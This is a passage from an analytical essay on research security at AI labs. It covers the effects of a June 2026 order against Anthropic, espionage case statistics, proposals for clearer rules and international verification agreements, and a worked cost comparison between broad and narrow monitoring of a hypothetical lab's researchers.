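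As of early December, no one seems to have measured how the June 2026 order against Anthropic affected open research or recruitment. The order lasted only 18 days, so any effect on publications or migration would be hard to detect this soon. Most of the vetting proposals that followed it have not been adopted. The labs could measure the response sooner by comparing how often foreign and American candidates accepted job offers before and after June. If acceptances fell among foreigners but not Americans, and fell more at Anthropic than at its rivals, the order would be a likely cause.

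### Theft, deterrence and clear rules

The government had real thefts to worry about. CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) lists 152 publicly reported cases, excluding smuggling and more than 1,200 intellectual-property lawsuits. Where CSIS could identify the actor and the aim, 48 percent of cases involved commercial technology. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) argues that economic espionage was a significant part of China's Thousand Talents Program, which recruited scientists from abroad, and that companies were targets as well as universities.

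In 2022 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information and technology. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) cites this number as evidence of the threat. The investigations are based on suspicions rather than proven thefts, but it would be a serious problem if even a small fraction of them involved actual theft.

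Enforcement may also deter thefts, and deterred thefts leave no record. An engineer who reads that a colleague went to prison might decide not to copy a file, just as a professor who reads about Gang Chen might decide not to write a paper. The studies of output measure lost papers and citations but can't measure how many thefts were prevented. They therefore show that the investigations harmed research, but they don't show that the harm outweighed the benefit. For an AI lab, preventing the theft of one frontier model might justify the loss of a great many citations.

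That is an argument for protecting model weights, but not for watching people of one origin. A third of the cases in which CSIS could identify the actor involved non-Chinese people, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited. A check aimed at Chinese staff would miss them. Donovan, who worked on research security at the White House, thinks the government has concentrated too much on university staff and partnerships. He would focus more on private companies, where most sensitive technology originates.

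Clear rules might reduce the fear without weakening enforcement. In Xie and colleagues' survey, 84 percent of the 445 scientists who meant to avoid federal grants feared legal liability for mistakes in forms. Researchers can protect themselves from that liability if the forms are precise and they can correct errors without punishment. University administrators react to vague rules too. Donovan says those who are unsure what is allowed often take the most cautious approach possible, while scientists remain free to work elsewhere.

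In 2024 the NIH's director acknowledged that government actions had created a difficult climate for Asian researchers. According to the journal commentary *Pandora's Box*, the Asian American Scholar Forum's director responded that writing policies down makes them more transparent and reduces racial bias. This opinion deserves some weight because the group opposed the investigations, but nobody seems to have tested whether clearer rules make scientists more willing to apply for grants.

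An agreement could also give researchers something in return for monitoring. At the National Academies workshop, the physicist Norbert Holtkamp proposed that countries with common values agree on research rules and ways to verify them. Their scientists would then get faster approval for joint projects, like travelers in an airport's trusted-passenger lane. For AI, a researcher whose lab had passed inspection might be allowed to work with foreign safety teams without a new review each time.

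### What a few percent of applicants is worth

Suppose the invented lab fills 200 research posts a year from 4,000 qualified applicants and can rank them correctly. People of Chinese origin make up 30 percent of the applicants at every level of ability, so they would normally get 60 of the posts.

The lab can choose between the two monitoring designs from the Paris example. The broad version, in which inspectors read raw logs and messages, deters some applicants of Chinese origin and nobody else. The lab still fills every post, but it replaces each person it loses with someone slightly lower on the list, whose work is worth $300,000 a year less. If people stay for three years, each lost hire costs the lab $900,000.

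Suppose the narrow version, automated code review, deters nobody and catches as many violations as the broad version, but costs $4 million a year more. The extra cost is $2.5 million for five more staff and $1.5 million for software and audits.

| Chinese-origin applicants put off | Share of all applicants | Hires lost | Cost of lost hires | Compared with paying $4 million for narrow monitoring |
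|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 3 | $2.7 million | Broad is cheaper by $1.3 million |
| 10% | 3% | 6 | $5.4 million | Narrow is cheaper by $1.4 million |
| 15% | 4.5% | 9 | $8.1 million | Narrow is cheaper by $4.1 million |

The two versions cost the same if broad monitoring deters about 7 percent of Chinese-origin applicants, or just over 2 percent of all applicants. The last row uses the 15 percent drop in doctoral enrollment, which followed years of political hostility, so it is probably too high for monitoring alone. But the best students were the most likely to stay away, and other applicants may dislike having inspectors read their messages.

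The result depends heavily on how good the replacements are. If the gap were $100,000 a year instead of $300,000, losing nine hires would cost only $2.7 million, and broad monitoring would save the lab money. The assumption that both versions catch the same violations matters even more, since one missed secret training run could cause far more than $4 million in damage.

If only one lab monitored its researchers, it would lose these applicants to its competitors. If an agreement imposed the same monitoring on every lab in its member countries, applicants could not avoid it by joining a rival, and each lab would lose fewer of them. Those who still wanted to avoid it would have to leave the field or move to a country outside the agreement, where inspectors could not follow their work.
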